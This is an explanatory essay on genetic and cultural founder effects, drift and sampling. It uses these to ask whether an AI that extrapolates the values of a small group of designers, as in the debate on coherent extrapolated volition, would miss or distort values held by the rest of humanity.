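# Founder Effects, Drift and Population Size in Culture, and What They Suggest About Taking an AI's Values From a Small Group

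## Why compare an AI's designers to the founders of a population?

A founder effect is the loss or distortion of variety that occurs when a small part of an old population starts a new one. Biologists use the idea to explain why isolated groups of people or other animals often differ genetically from the populations they came from. Researchers who study culture have since applied it, and the related idea of drift, to things people learn from one another, such as songs, techniques and moral norms. If a very powerful AI took its values from the few people who designed it, those people would resemble the founders of a population, because any values they happened to lack might be missing from then on.

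### Variation, selection, drift and founding

Members of any population differ from one another, and parents pass some of these differences to their children. In biology, genes carry them. A gene often has several forms, called variants, and each child receives one copy of the gene from each parent. Over generations, some variants become more common and others disappear.

Selection is change that occurs because some variants, or the groups that hold them, spread or survive better than others. A variant that protects against malaria becomes more common in places with malaria because more of its carriers live to have children. Drift is change that comes from chance in who reproduces, not from any advantage of the variant. Suppose only one person in a village of twenty carries a certain harmless variant. If that person dies childless, or has two children who both happen to inherit the other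 copy of the gene, the variant disappears from the village. With different luck, it could have doubled. In a city of a million where one person in twenty carries the variant, there are fifty thousand carriers, and such accidents nearly cancel out. Drift is therefore strongest in small populations. Mutation and migration bring in new variants, but a small, closed community regains variety slowly.

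When a small group founds a new population, this kind of chance acts all at once. A few hundred people cannot carry every variant found among the millions they leave behind, and they seldom carry the others in the same proportions. The biologist Ernst Mayr described this founder effect in full in 1942.

The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, are among the best-documented human examples. About 400 settlers, mainly from what is now Switzerland, founded the community in the 1700s. Their descendants marry within the community and number about 43,000. Some founders left far more descendants than others, so 128 of them account for over 95% of the average genome today. Mitchell, Onyenobi and colleagues (2025), in *Exonic Variation and Its Clinical Impact in 7221 Old Order Amish*, compared the protein-coding DNA of 7,221 Amish adults with that of the same number of white British participants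 in UK Biobank, a large health study. They counted 146,334 variants among the Amish, 14% as many as the 1,067,781 among the British. Nearly all the difference was in rare variants. The two groups had similar numbers of variants with a frequency above 1% (53,460 among the Amish and 57,012 among the British), but the British had about eleven times as many rarer ones.

A few rare variants became more common among the Amish. One that causes high cholesterol has a frequency of 6.7% among the Amish and 0.03% in the British sample. Another, which appears to protect the heart, has a frequency of 2.3%, compared with less than 0.01% in other Europeans, so the variants that became more common by chance were not all harmful. Later population growth did not restore the missing variation. A random sample of 507 British participants had as many different gene-disabling variants as all 7,221 Amish participants.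 Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap has another cause, since the British participants' ancestors probably came from a wider area.

Other populations show the same pattern. In *A population-specific reference panel empowers genetic studies of Anabaptist populations*, Hou, Kember and colleagues (2017) found about 995,000 rare variants in 102 unrelated Amish and Mennonites, compared with about 3.5 million in equal-sized samples of other Europeans. The number of common variants was about the same. In *Rare diseases load through the study of a regional population*, Michel, Moreau and colleagues (2025) studied Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean, a region of Quebec where a small group settled and the population then grew very fast. The region lacks 43% of the rare disease-causing variants in their Quebec sample, while equal-sized urban samples lack 25%. But 66% of its people carry at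 least one of the disease variants that became common through the founding of Quebec or of the region, compared with 18% in the cities. A founding group thus has nearly all of its source population's common variants and lacks most of the rare ones, but chance makes a few of the rare ones common.

### Inheritance by learning

Mitchell and colleagues also report that 78% of their Amish participants have one of eight family names, which they attribute to the small founding population and later drift. People pass down surnames by custom rather than through DNA, but a surname can die out or become dominant in a community much as a gene variant can.

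Researchers on cultural evolution treat much of human life this way. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, started the field with mathematical models of human behaviour. Researchers use "culture" to mean information that people acquire from one another by teaching and imitation. According to *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution*, this includes ideas, knowledge, beliefs, values, skills and attitudes. The alternative forms of a cultural trait are variants too. Examples in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* include attending a church, a mosque, a synagogue or none of them, and identifying with the political left or right.

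Each biological idea has a cultural version. Selection occurs when a boat design spreads because the people who use it catch more fish. Drift occurs when a lullaby disappears because the two women who knew it happened to have no grandchildren nearby. A cultural founder effect occurs when a new settlement lacks the lullaby because nobody on the settlers' ship knew it.

The match is imperfect. Genes come from two parents at conception, whereas people learn from many others throughout their lives, so a new behaviour can spread through a population in much less than a generation, as *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* explains. People also prefer to copy those who seem skilled, successful or prestigious, or who resemble them, according to *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake*, and they sometimes favour whatever most people already do. These tendencies, called transmission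 biases, can keep a tradition stable despite chance, or change it quickly for reasons unrelated to chance.

Values may be passed on more like genes than most of culture is. *Context congruence* describes ideologies and values as traits that tend to pass from parents to children and persist, while things learned from peers change faster. How much people learn from their parents overall is less certain. *Memory, innovation and vertical learning* cites a study estimating that the Aka, a foraging people of the Central African Republic, learn over 80% of their cultural traits from their parents, but notes that other researchers dispute such estimates.

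### Coherent extrapolated volition

The link to AI comes from a proposal about what a superintelligent machine should do if its builders could make it do anything. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the builders should not write down a list of moral principles, because the list would make their mistakes permanent. Arbital, an online reference work on making AI pursue the right goals, later illustrated the danger in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* with the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told such a machine to arrange glorious deaths in battle.

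Yudkowsky's alternative begins with the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. If someone bent on revenge would give it up after a long conversation about what revenge does to societies, their extrapolated volition does not include revenge. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to model people growing and arguing together, rather than each in isolation.

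"Coherent" refers to agreement. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly coincide. It would stop humanity from being destroyed, for example, but would not decide which pizza toppings people eat. The strength and clarity of a wish matter as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a faint and confused one of 60%. A wish also counts for less when the extrapolation is unpredictable, when it contradicts itself, or when it is so far from people's present selves that they could not understand it. Yudkowsky wanted these discounts to be larger for "do this" than for "don't do that". He meant the procedure as a starting point, which the extrapolated wishes could rewrite or replace. Nobody has built such a system, and Arbital treats it as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and better suited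 to a later machine whose purpose people might agree on in advance.

Somebody must still decide whose volitions the AI extrapolates. These people are called the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky proposed that it include all living humans. A narrow base would contain only a small group, such as the AI's designers.

### The argument for a narrow base, and the reply

The case for extrapolating the volitions of only a small group appears in Arbital's discussion of whether to include all mammals as well as all humans. The page gives two reasons to leave animals out. If people would, on reflection, want to give animals a say, extrapolating human volitions will lead to that anyway, and if they would not, including animals from the start locks in a mistake. The extrapolated volitions of animals might also be horrifying by human standards. The page concedes that both reasons count equally against including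 the rest of humanity.

The same argument can be made with designers who care about everyone in place of the humans. If the designers would decide, with more knowledge and longer thought, that everyone should have a say, then a base of designers alone reaches that result with one extra step. If they would decide against it, then including everyone was a mistake by their own best judgement, and a wide base has already given votes to people who may use them to keep the base wide. So the narrow base does at least as well in both cases, as the designers would judge it. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly on a different question. He preferred a collective procedure to one that grants each individual's wishes separately, because a collective procedure could turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse.

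Arbital illustrates the designers' worry with the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after full reflection, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. Designers who abhor that outcome might ask why they should hand over control.

The reply rests mainly on fairness. The people who build the AI have no special claim to decide humanity's future, and extrapolating only themselves and their friends would wrong everyone else and give them a reason to fight over the project. Arbital therefore looks for a boundary that people could converge on without bargaining, which game theorists call a Schelling point, and settles on "the people who are still alive". This group includes everyone who could support the project or object to it. It also includes small children and uncontacted tribes, because ignoring powerless people who will live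 in the resulting future seems worse than ignoring the dead. If the living would on reflection want to include the dead, the AI can add them later.

Arbital suggests giving the contributors a veto as a safeguard against the 90% scenario. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition, and the contributors' extrapolated volition would then accept or reject the result but could not edit it. If the result were rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they held unchecked power. If the second result were also rejected, the AI would shut down.

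A commenter on the page doubts that giving equal weight to every living person is as natural a boundary as it looks. Others could argue for weighting people by their present influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived or future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights are an odd choice if the aim is to avoid conflict, because they sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators best placed to cause trouble.

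Even if the boundary holds, fairness is a reason to include people whether or not including them improves the answer. But fairness doesn't settle whether designers who extrapolated only themselves would arrive at worse values. Yudkowsky comes closer to that question when he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its values, but each could advise the other to extrapolate the values of the whole world, so he resolves to do that himself. A designer who is confident of having better values than al-Qaeda can deny that the two cases are alike. But when a questioner proposed relying on an unusually wise minority, Yudkowsky replied that programmers who choose the test of wisdom are taking over the world by proxy. He added that if the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI must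 extrapolate them further, and it could do the same for everyone.

### What founding populations add

The founder effect suggests a different reason for caution, one that would apply even to designers who were kind, fair-minded and right to trust themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self", and that the billions now alive "carry the seed complexity" of the future. If a few designers hold only part of the range of human values, their extrapolation may start from the wrong values, or from too few. The worry divides into three claims.

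1. A small base omits values at the start, because a handful of people cannot hold everything that billions of people value.
2. The values that descend from a small base wander afterwards, changing by chance and not for good reasons.
3. Demanding content decays, because skills and traditions that are hard to learn need many people to carry them.

Any of these could be true without the others. A colony might leave most rare variants behind and then grow so fast that drift barely changes what remains. Decay can happen even when the founders are a good sample and people choose carefully whom to copy. In one disputed account of prehistoric Tasmania, everyone tried to imitate the most skilled person and still fell short. Omission bears most directly on the argument for a narrow base, because that argument relies on the designers' extrapolated selves to notice and repair whatever the designers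 lack. Wandering and decay matter if values must be copied or taught many times on their way from the designers to the AI and its successors.

All three claims apply to AI by analogy. An argument by analogy infers that a new case will have the same outcome as a known case because the two share certain features. The inference is only as good as the causal link between those features and the outcome. Someone who concluded that a whale has gills because it is shaped like a fish would be wrong, since a streamlined body does not produce gills. The comparison with founders therefore supports the claims only if small founding groups really have the effects that people attribute to them, in culture as well as in genes, and if whatever causes those effects is also at work when an AI takes its values from a few people. The comparison could still fail if something in the AI case cancels the effect.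 Settlers cannot recover a song that none of them ever heard, but an AI could give its designers' extrapolated selves a full account of values they never held. It is an open question whether knowing about those values would lead them to share them.

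## How much of a population's variety does a small founding group miss?

Ernst Mayr's founder effect is a claim about sampling. He wrote in 1942 that founders "carried with them only a very small proportion" of their parent population's variability. His example, which Tim Tyler quotes in *The Real Founder Effect*, was the reef heron. Over most of its range, 10% to 30% of the birds are white and the rest are grey. At the edges of the range, New Zealand and the Marquesas Islands have only grey herons, while half the herons on the Tuamotu Islands are white. Mayr thought the genes of the first arrivals very likely explained the difference.

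A small founding group can easily miss a common variant by chance. If one heron in five is white and the rest are grey, five herons that reach an island at random will all be grey about a third of the time.

In 1954 Mayr went further and proposed that, because genes interact, drift and selection could together cause a "genetic revolution" that sends a population in a new evolutionary direction. That theory remains controversial, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Founder Events and Speciation* (2006), though the university's Alan Templeton defends it. Calculating how much variety a small founding group is likely to miss doesn't depend on the theory.

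### The chance of missing a variant

Suppose a share p of a large population holds some variant. A founder drawn at random lacks it with probability 1 − p, so if the draws are independent, the chance that all n founders lack it is (1 − p)^n. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* (Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman, 2024) gives the formula for genes, where the exponent is 2N because each of N founders carries two copies.

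With 20 founders, a value that 5% of people hold is missing 36% of the time, and a value that 1% hold is missing 82% of the time. About 80 million people alive today would share a value held by 1% of the population, so such a value need not be obscure.

| Share of people who hold the value | Chance that 20 founders all lack it | 100 founders | 300 founders | 1,000 founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
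| 10% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

As a rule of thumb, a group needs about 3/p founders for a 95% chance of including a variant held by a fraction p of the population. That means about 300 founders for a value held by 1% of people and 3,000 for one held by 0.1%. A group needs about 750 founders for the same chance of including all of a hundred different values that are each held by 1% of people, if holding one value has no bearing on holding another.

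The size of the source population hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the founding group. Twenty people drawn from a city are about as likely to miss a particular value as twenty drawn from the whole world, if that value is equally common in both.

If 1% of a population holds a value and one of those holders happens to be among a new group's 20 founders, the value starts at 5% in that group. Its average frequency over many foundings is still 1%, because the many groups that lack it balance the few in which it is several times more common than in the original population. Both outcomes occur in the Amish, who lack some rare gene variants found in their source population and carry others at higher frequencies.

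### Why common variants survive

Geneticists also often measure variety by expected heterozygosity, the chance that two gene copies drawn at random from a population are different variants. If a source population has expected heterozygosity H and N of its people found a new population, the founders carry 2N gene copies between them. When two copies are drawn at random from the founders' large pool of possible offspring, there is a 1/(2N) chance that both descend from the same founding copy and are therefore identical. Otherwise they descend from two separate draws from the source population, which differ with probability H. The new population's expected heterozygosity is therefore H × (1 − 1/(2N)).

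Ten founders carry 20 gene copies, so they keep 95% of the heterozygosity. The same calculation works for a cultural trait if each of 20 founders holds one variant of it. Twenty draws still miss a variant with a frequency of 1% about 82% of the time. Losing such a variant barely lowers heterozygosity, because two random draws seldom include it.

Suppose a trait has 22 variants, two held by 40% of people each and twenty held by 1% each. Two people chosen at random hold different variants 68% of the time, which is the trait's heterozygosity. If 20 people start a new population, that figure falls to 64% on average. Both common variants almost certainly survive, but only about four of the twenty rare ones do. The new population has therefore lost nearly three quarters of the variants but only 5% of the heterozygosity.

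Real genes behave the same way. Allendorf and colleagues describe an immune-system gene with 45 variants in a sample of 50 breeding pairs of Magellanic penguins. Two penguins would keep 75% of the heterozygosity but carry only four copies of the gene, so at least 41 of the 45 variants would be lost. Larger groups lose less, but they still lose a greater share of the variants than of the heterozygosity. *Maintenance of Genetic Diversity in an Introduced Island Population of Guanacos* reports a simulation of the founding of a herd on Staats Island by 15 guanacos, wild relatives of the llama. The average number of variants per gene site fell from 12.8 to 9.1, a loss of 29%, while heterozygosity fell by only 3.5%. A population crash about 25 years after the introduction reduced the average to 6.6 variants per site but had no immediate effect on heterozygosity.

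For traits that come in degrees, such as how much weight a person gives to loyalty, the relevant quantity is the average. Let σ be the standard deviation, roughly the distance between a typical person and the population's average. The sum of n independent draws has a variance of nσ², so their mean has a variance of σ²/n, and the founders' average typically misses the population's by about σ/√n. With 20 founders that is 0.22σ, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale where people's scores have a standard deviation of 15. Halving the error takes four times as many founders. Twenty random people would reproduce a population's average outlook fairly well but miss most of its minority convictions.

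Whether the missing variants matter depends on how far ahead one looks. Allendorf and colleagues imagine captive birds that are about to return to the wild, where selection will favour endurance in flight. One population has two equally common variants of a gene, worth 1 and 1.1 units of endurance. Another has almost only the 1-unit variant, plus a 1.2-unit variant at a frequency of 1%. The first population improves faster at the start because its heterozygosity is higher, but the second can end up with greater endurance if it does not lose its rare variant by chance. *Allelic Richness following Population Founding Events* argues more generally that, if selection alone is at work, the best variant present at the start limits what a population can reach.

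### Growth after the founding

A founding group rarely stays small, and its growth rate strongly affects how much variety is finally lost. In 1975 the geneticists Masatoshi Nei, Takeo Maruyama and Ranajit Chakraborty modelled populations that shrink suddenly and then recover, an event called a bottleneck. They compared groups of 2 and 10 that either doubled every generation or grew slowly. According to Memorial University's summary, *Effect of Bottlenecks on heterozygosity*, a population with ten founders loses very little heterozygosity if it doubles each generation, and even one with two founders recovers quickly at that rate. The loss is severe only when a population starts with two founders and grows slowly, because each generation it spends below about ten is in effect another bottleneck.

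The formula for heterozygosity shows why. Each generation multiplies what remains by 1 − 1/(2N), using that generation's N. If N doubles every time, the factors quickly approach 1 and the losses nearly stop. If N barely grows, the population pays almost the full price again and again. Multiplying the factors together, and ignoring new mutations, gives these totals:

| Founders | Growth per generation | Heterozygosity that remains in the end |
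|---|---|---|
| 10 | doubles | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 57% |
| 2 | doubles | 58% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% |

Ten founders whose descendants grow slowly end up no better off than two whose descendants double.

Fast growth prevents further loss, but it cannot bring back a variant that no founder carried, and mutation replaces lost variety extremely slowly. Allendorf and colleagues estimate that the number of generations needed to reach a new balance is roughly one divided by the mutation rate, or ten million generations for a rate of one in ten million. They also describe a 57-generation experiment in which some fruit fly populations went through a brief, severe bottleneck and others through a long, mild one. The experimenters matched the bottlenecks to reduce heterozygosity by the same amount. Heterozygosity was similar under both treatments, but the severely bottlenecked populations had fewer variants.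 A tiny founding group that then grows very fast resembles the severe case.

### Founders who resemble one another

All these formulas use the number of independent draws from the source population, and the number of founders can be a poor estimate of that, sometimes even too low. Allendorf and colleagues imagine loggers who clear a forest of 500 pines but leave one tree, which holds 5,000 seeds fertilised by pollen from the whole forest. A new forest grown from those seeds would lose about 12.5% of the heterozygosity but almost none of the variants, because the seeds carry genes from hundreds of other trees.

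Human founders usually miss more of a population's variety than a random sample of the same size would, because people tend to leave with relatives and friends. *The Impact of Random and Lineal Fission on the Genetic Divergence* examines three village splits among the Yanomama, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, whose villages usually divide along family lines. In two typical, hostile splits, the resulting villages differed far more than a random division would have made them, as if the original village had been a quarter of its real size. The third split was unusually friendly, the two villages went on intermarrying, and they differed little more than they would have after a random division.

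The same reduction would matter a great deal in a group of 20. Suppose the founders come from five circles of four friends, and the members of each circle share all their values. The group then amounts to five independent draws. The chance of missing a value held by 5% of the population rises from 36% to 77%, and the typical error in the average doubles, from 0.22σ to 0.45σ. Real friends don't agree on everything, so a real group would amount to between 5 and 20 independent draws.

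Self-selection causes a different problem, which a larger group does not solve. Tyler notes that the first animals to reach an island may be unusually strong or hardy, so they are not a random sample. If the people who join a venture score, on average, half a standard deviation above everyone else on some trait, the average of 20 recruits will be off by about that much, and so will the average of 20,000. Adding recruits only makes the group more representative of the kind of person who joins. Self-selection can also over-represent a value. If a rare moral conviction draws people to the venture, nearly all the founders may hold it.

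Tyler's second objection concerns what happens after the founders arrive. Mayr thought small populations explained why islands have so many dwarf, giant and oddly coloured animals. Tyler thinks a more likely explanation is that island species face less competition, so they can take up ways of life that rivals would block on the mainland. A difference between a colony and its source is therefore weak evidence of a founder effect unless we can rule out a response to the new surroundings.

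### A chosen group or a lottery

A 2011 debate about coherent extrapolated volition on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, centred on the difference between a selected group and a random one. In *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a writer using the name Phlebas argued that the AI should extrapolate only a subset of humanity, and suggested winners of any Nobel Prize except the Peace Prize. Phlebas noted that scanning seven billion brains might be impossible and that some people would refuse. Phlebas also thought distinguished scientists were more likely than people in general to turn out kind after extrapolation, and would contradict one another less, which would make it easier to get any clear answer. Phlebas thought the unfairness of leaving people out mattered very little compared with these advantages.

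Phlebas rejected a base of one person because that person might be a psychopath, but argued in the post that in a larger group "the law of large numbers applies and the risk diminishes." Under this law, the average of independent draws approaches the average of the pool they come from as the number of draws grows, which supports part of the argument. If 1% of people were psychopaths, a random group of 20 would have an 18% chance of including at least one, but practically no chance of having a psychopathic majority.

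The law of large numbers gives much less support to choosing Nobel laureates, because a large sample of laureates comes to resemble laureates as a whole, not necessarily humanity. Phlebas counted the laureates' similarity as an advantage because it reduces contradiction, but it also reduces the number of independent draws. Phlebas conceded that everyone in such a small group might fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

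Several replies criticised the selection. One commenter saw no reason to link great science with moral character, and added that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which the extrapolation is supposed to supply anyway. Another warned against relying on a "demographically, neurologically and ideologically similar group with unusually large egos" and proposed a lottery, which would remove most of the practical difficulties without favouring any type of person. According to the sampling formulas, a thousand people drawn at random from all of humanity would almost certainly include any given value held by 1% of people, with a tiny fraction of the effort of scanning everyone. They would still miss a value held by 0.1% more than a third of the time.

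Phlebas answered that somebody would still have to count everyone and make the winners take part, and suggested opening the lottery only to volunteers, which brings self-selection back. Suppose that 1% of people hold a certain value, perhaps a religious objection to machines that judge human wishes, and that they are a tenth as likely as others to apply. Only about 0.1% of applicants then hold it, and a lottery for 300 places has a 74% chance of selecting nobody who does, compared with 5% if they applied at the same rate as everyone else. Adding places would not help if none of them applied.

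The commenter who proposed the lottery also worried that the result might harm any groups left out. Phlebas replied that even including all of humanity protects a small group only if the procedure is very sensitive to small groups' wishes, and that such a procedure might never find enough agreement to do anything.

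## Do founding events narrow a culture?

The sampling formulas predict that a small founding group will leave most rare variants behind, in culture as in genes. Birds offer the cleanest test of this prediction. *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40% of bird species learn their songs or calls from other members of their species. Conservationists who move rare birds also usually know how many they released, when, and where the birds came from.

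### Songs on new islands

The North Island saddleback, a forest bird, once lived across much of New Zealand's North Island. By the late 1800s about 500 remained, all on Hen Island. In January 1964 wildlife officers moved 23 of them to the neighbouring Chicken Islands, and many more releases followed. Later colonies often started with birds from earlier ones, so the species has gone through a serial founder effect, in which each new settlement starts from the last and variety falls at each step. *Genetic diversity and population viability in translocated North Island saddleback* (Ruarus, Rioux Paquette and colleagues, 2011) describes one such chain, from Hen Island to Cuvier Island, then to Tiritiri Matangi, then to Zealandia, a fenced sanctuary in Wellington that began with 39 birds in 2002.

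The ecologist Kevin Parker made 2,700 recordings of male saddlebacks on 13 islands and distinguished 202 songs, 70% of which occurred on only one island (*Birds invent new songs in evolutionary fast-forward*, 2011). His thesis, *The impacts of translocation on the cultural evolution of song* (2011), found clear signs of up to three successive bottlenecks. *The effects of translocation-induced isolation and fragmentation on the cultural evolution of bird song* (Parker, Anderson and colleagues, 2012) reported that repeated translocation had reduced the variety of song within islands, and that two distinct lineages of song had formed in less than 50 years. A later thesis, *Temporal changes in cultural diversity across a growing meta-population*, also found less diverse song in populations that had been through more translocations.

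Parker thinks that the settlers left some songs behind and that birds on the new islands added others by inventing them or miscopying old ones. Each island can therefore have fewer songs than its source even if the islands together have more.

The same birds lost very little genetic variety. Ruarus and colleagues examined five gene sites in the Zealandia population and in another on Kapiti Island, also three steps from Hen Island. Both populations had every variant that their immediate sources had. They lacked only one variant from Hen Island, where a single sampled bird carried it. Simulations predicted that Zealandia would keep 95% of its source's heterozygosity and Kapiti 90%. The choice of sites may explain part of the contrast with song, since each site had only three or four variants and few of those were rare. But songs are also easier to lose, because a song survives only if a young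 male hears it and takes it up, while a gene variant can pass to any chick its carrier raises.

Songs are also easier to replace than gene variants. On Motuihe Island, the saddlebacks' repertoire and the diversity of their songs rose dramatically in 11 years, probably in large part because of new songs. At Shakespear Regional Park, managers released birds from two song cultures together. Many young males there invented their own songs, even when an adult tutor lived nearby, and no male in the first generation sang songs from both source populations.

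Other species show a similar mixture of loss and recovery. People have introduced the common myna to many countries, and Hill and Pawley (2019) compared introduced birds with native ones in *Reduced song complexity in founder populations of a widely distributed songbird*. The British Ornithologists' Union reports that the introduced birds had fewer unique songs, with fewer syllables. Cirl buntings reintroduced to a new site also began with a smaller repertoire than their source population, but Crates and colleagues note that their repertoire later grew to the same size as the source population's. In captive zebra finches that had never heard an adult tutor, normal wild song reappeared within four generations. Some content can evidently return even if no founder had it, perhaps because finches are born with a strong bias towards certain sounds.

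### A song that disappeared from the wild

The regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird, has lost song mainly because its population shrank. Flocks of hundreds once roamed south-eastern Australia, but fewer than 300 birds remain, thinly spread over a huge range. Fathers don't sing while they raise their young, so a young male has to find other adult males to learn from. In *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021) classified the songs of 146 wild males. They found that 27% did not sing their region's usual song, including 12% who sang only the songs of other species, such as the noisy friarbird. Those 12% had fewer males of their own species nearby. Variety across the whole population had increased because the shared song was breaking down.

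Males with unusual songs were less likely to have a mate. One of the unusual songs was the typical Blue Mountains song cut to half its syllables. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity*, found that among males with a known song, the share singing this short version rose from 5% in 2015 to 91% in 2022, while the share singing the full version fell from 73% to none. As the short song spread, males who sang it became more likely to find mates. Appleby and colleagues suggest that females had come to prefer whichever song was common, although pairs nested less often than pairs with a full-song male had before.

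The zoo population had a more extreme start. Zookeepers founded it with nestlings that carried wild genes but were too young to have learned any song. Keepers then raised young males together, away from adults. The birds seem to have copied one another and ended up with an adult song that resembles juvenile babbling. Since 2020, keepers have taught young zoo males the full Blue Mountains song with recordings and two wild-caught tutors, and the zoo birds are now the only ones known to sing it.

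### Do languages lose sounds with distance from Africa?

The best-known claim of a serial founder effect in human culture concerns phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "bat" and "pat". In *Phonemic diversity supports a serial founder effect model of language expansion from Africa* (2011), the psychologist Quentin Atkinson examined 504 languages and found that those farther from Africa tend to have fewer phonemes. He argued that small bands of migrants had repeatedly lost sounds as humanity spread. In his analysis, neither recent population history nor the similarity of languages within a family explained the pattern.

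Michael Cysouw, Dan Dediu and Steven Moran replied in 2012 that Atkinson's result was an artefact of poor data, biased methods and unjustified assumptions. His source, the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, sorts languages into a few broad size classes for vowels, consonants and tones, which is much coarser than a count of sounds. In 2015 Nicole Creanza and colleagues compared 2,082 languages and found that phoneme counts do not follow the pattern a serial founder effect predicts. The sound inventories of isolated languages varied more in size than those of languages with many neighbours, and were not simply smaller.

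The mechanism is also a problem, because nearly every adult speaker of a language uses all its phonemes, so even a boatload of twenty would take the full set with them. Sounds could disappear only later, through some change in how the small community speaks. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, argues that different cultural cases resemble genetic inheritance to different degrees, which makes it hard to build a single Darwinian theory of culture. Songs that only some birds in a population sing resemble gene variants fairly closely, unlike phonemes that everyone shares.

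### Folklore, music and survey answers

*Roots of Cultural Diversity* (2024), by the economists Oded Galor, Marc Klemp and Daniel Wainstock, is the most ambitious attempt to find a serial founder effect in human culture. It starts from the well-known result that genetic diversity falls steadily from Africa to South America. The economists measured the shortest route that early humans could have taken to each of 207 ethnic groups from Omo in Ethiopia, where archaeologists found very early remains of *Homo sapiens*. Distance along that route accounts for 86% of the variation in the groups' genetic diversity. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock then asked whether cultural diversity declines in the same way.

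For folklore they used the anthropologist Yuri Berezkin's catalogue of motifs, or recurring events and images, in the traditional stories of 958 ethnic groups. For music they used the ethnomusicologist Alan Lomax's classification of traditional songs by features such as vocal quality, melody and rhythm. They counted each group's different motifs or features. They compared groups on the same continent, so that differences between continents could not produce the result, and adjusted for latitude, location on a small island, how much food the land could produce, and how much food production potential varied within the territory.

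Counts of motifs don't measure values directly, so Galor and colleagues also used surveys. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart cover the norms, values and attitudes of more than 600,000 people in 112 countries. They measured how widely people in each country differed in their answers to 383 questions, and traced each country's population back to where its ancestors lived in 1500. A country's schools and laws might also make its people more or less alike, so they used the European Social Survey to compare people who had grown up in the same European country but whose families came from different places. This sample had more than 20,000 people, all born in Europe to migrant parents.

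All four measures fall with distance. The table gives the main estimates, which leave out Africa.

| Measure | Groups compared | Extra distance from East Africa | Difference that goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folklore motifs | 813 ethnic groups | 10,000 km | 59 fewer |
| Musical features | 630 ethnic groups | 10,000 km | 10 fewer |
| Spread of answers within countries | 96 countries | 20,000 km | 44% less |
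| Spread of answers among children of migrants | 99 ancestral homelands | 20,000 km | 27% less |

Galor and colleagues report averages of 87 motifs and 76 musical features per group, so the first two figures are declines of about two thirds of the average for folklore but only about an eighth for music. The 20,000 km in the survey estimates is the full range in the data. A difference that large would move a group of migrants' children from the middle of the ranking for spread of answers to the 29th percentile, and a country from the middle to the 2nd percentile.

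### How firm are the estimates?

The figure of 59 motifs is hard to apply to a typical group, because half of all groups have fewer than 62 motifs, while a few have hundreds. The paper's main model uses proportions instead, and in that model an extra 10,000 km goes with about 46% fewer motifs. Galor and colleagues leave out Africa because nobody knows exactly where on the continent humanity began, which makes distances within it unreliable, but leaving it out also makes the estimates larger. With Africa included, the decline in motifs is about 36%, the decline in spread across countries is about 30% instead of 44%, and the decline among migrants' children is about 15% instead of 27%.

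Distance also explains far less about culture than about genes. On its own, it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in folklore. *The Impact of the Prehistoric Out of Africa Migration on Cultural Diversity* (Galor, Klemp and Wainstock, 2023), a study of folklore alone, had found that how thoroughly scholars have studied a group matters much more. Continent and distance together accounted for 19% of the variation in motifs. Adding the number of publications that Berezkin had consulted on each group and the date of the first one raised the figure to 58%. The effect of distance shrank only slightly, which is some evidence that distance matters. But comparisons of groups within the same modern country, with all the adjustments, gave an imprecise estimate of about 33% fewer motifs per 10,000 km, with a margin of error from about 7% to about 50%.

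The musical data are also thin. Lomax's collection has four songs or fewer for half of the groups. Galor and colleagues adjust for the number of songs, but four songs give only a rough idea of what a people sings.

Societies are also not fully independent pieces of evidence, because neighbours borrow stories from one another and related societies inherit them from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Ten villages that tell the same tales because they all descend from one village are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. Galor and colleagues respond that people left Africa in many directions, so groups at the same distance from Africa often live thousands of kilometres apart. They also recalculated their margins of error to allow for similarity between groups within 500 km of one another. The margin hardly changed for folklore and grew by about 40% for music, and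 both results remained statistically significant.

That correction accounts for borrowing between close neighbours better than for shared descent over long distances. Hawaiians and Māori live about 7,000 km apart but descend from the same Polynesian voyagers. People also reached the far ends of each continent by only a few routes. A comparison of hundreds of groups within the Americas therefore rests on a few migrations, and anything else that changed along those routes could produce the same trend.

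### Founders' forgotten stories or descendants' biology?

Even if the decline is real, it may not be a cultural founder effect. The simplest cultural explanation is that each band of settlers left behind some stories and customs, as the saddlebacks left behind some songs. Galor and colleagues argue instead that each founding reduced the range of people's biological traits, which made societies less able to adapt and innovate and so limited their culture. They attribute the wider social effects of diversity to "an inseparable interplay between variations in cultural and biological attributes".

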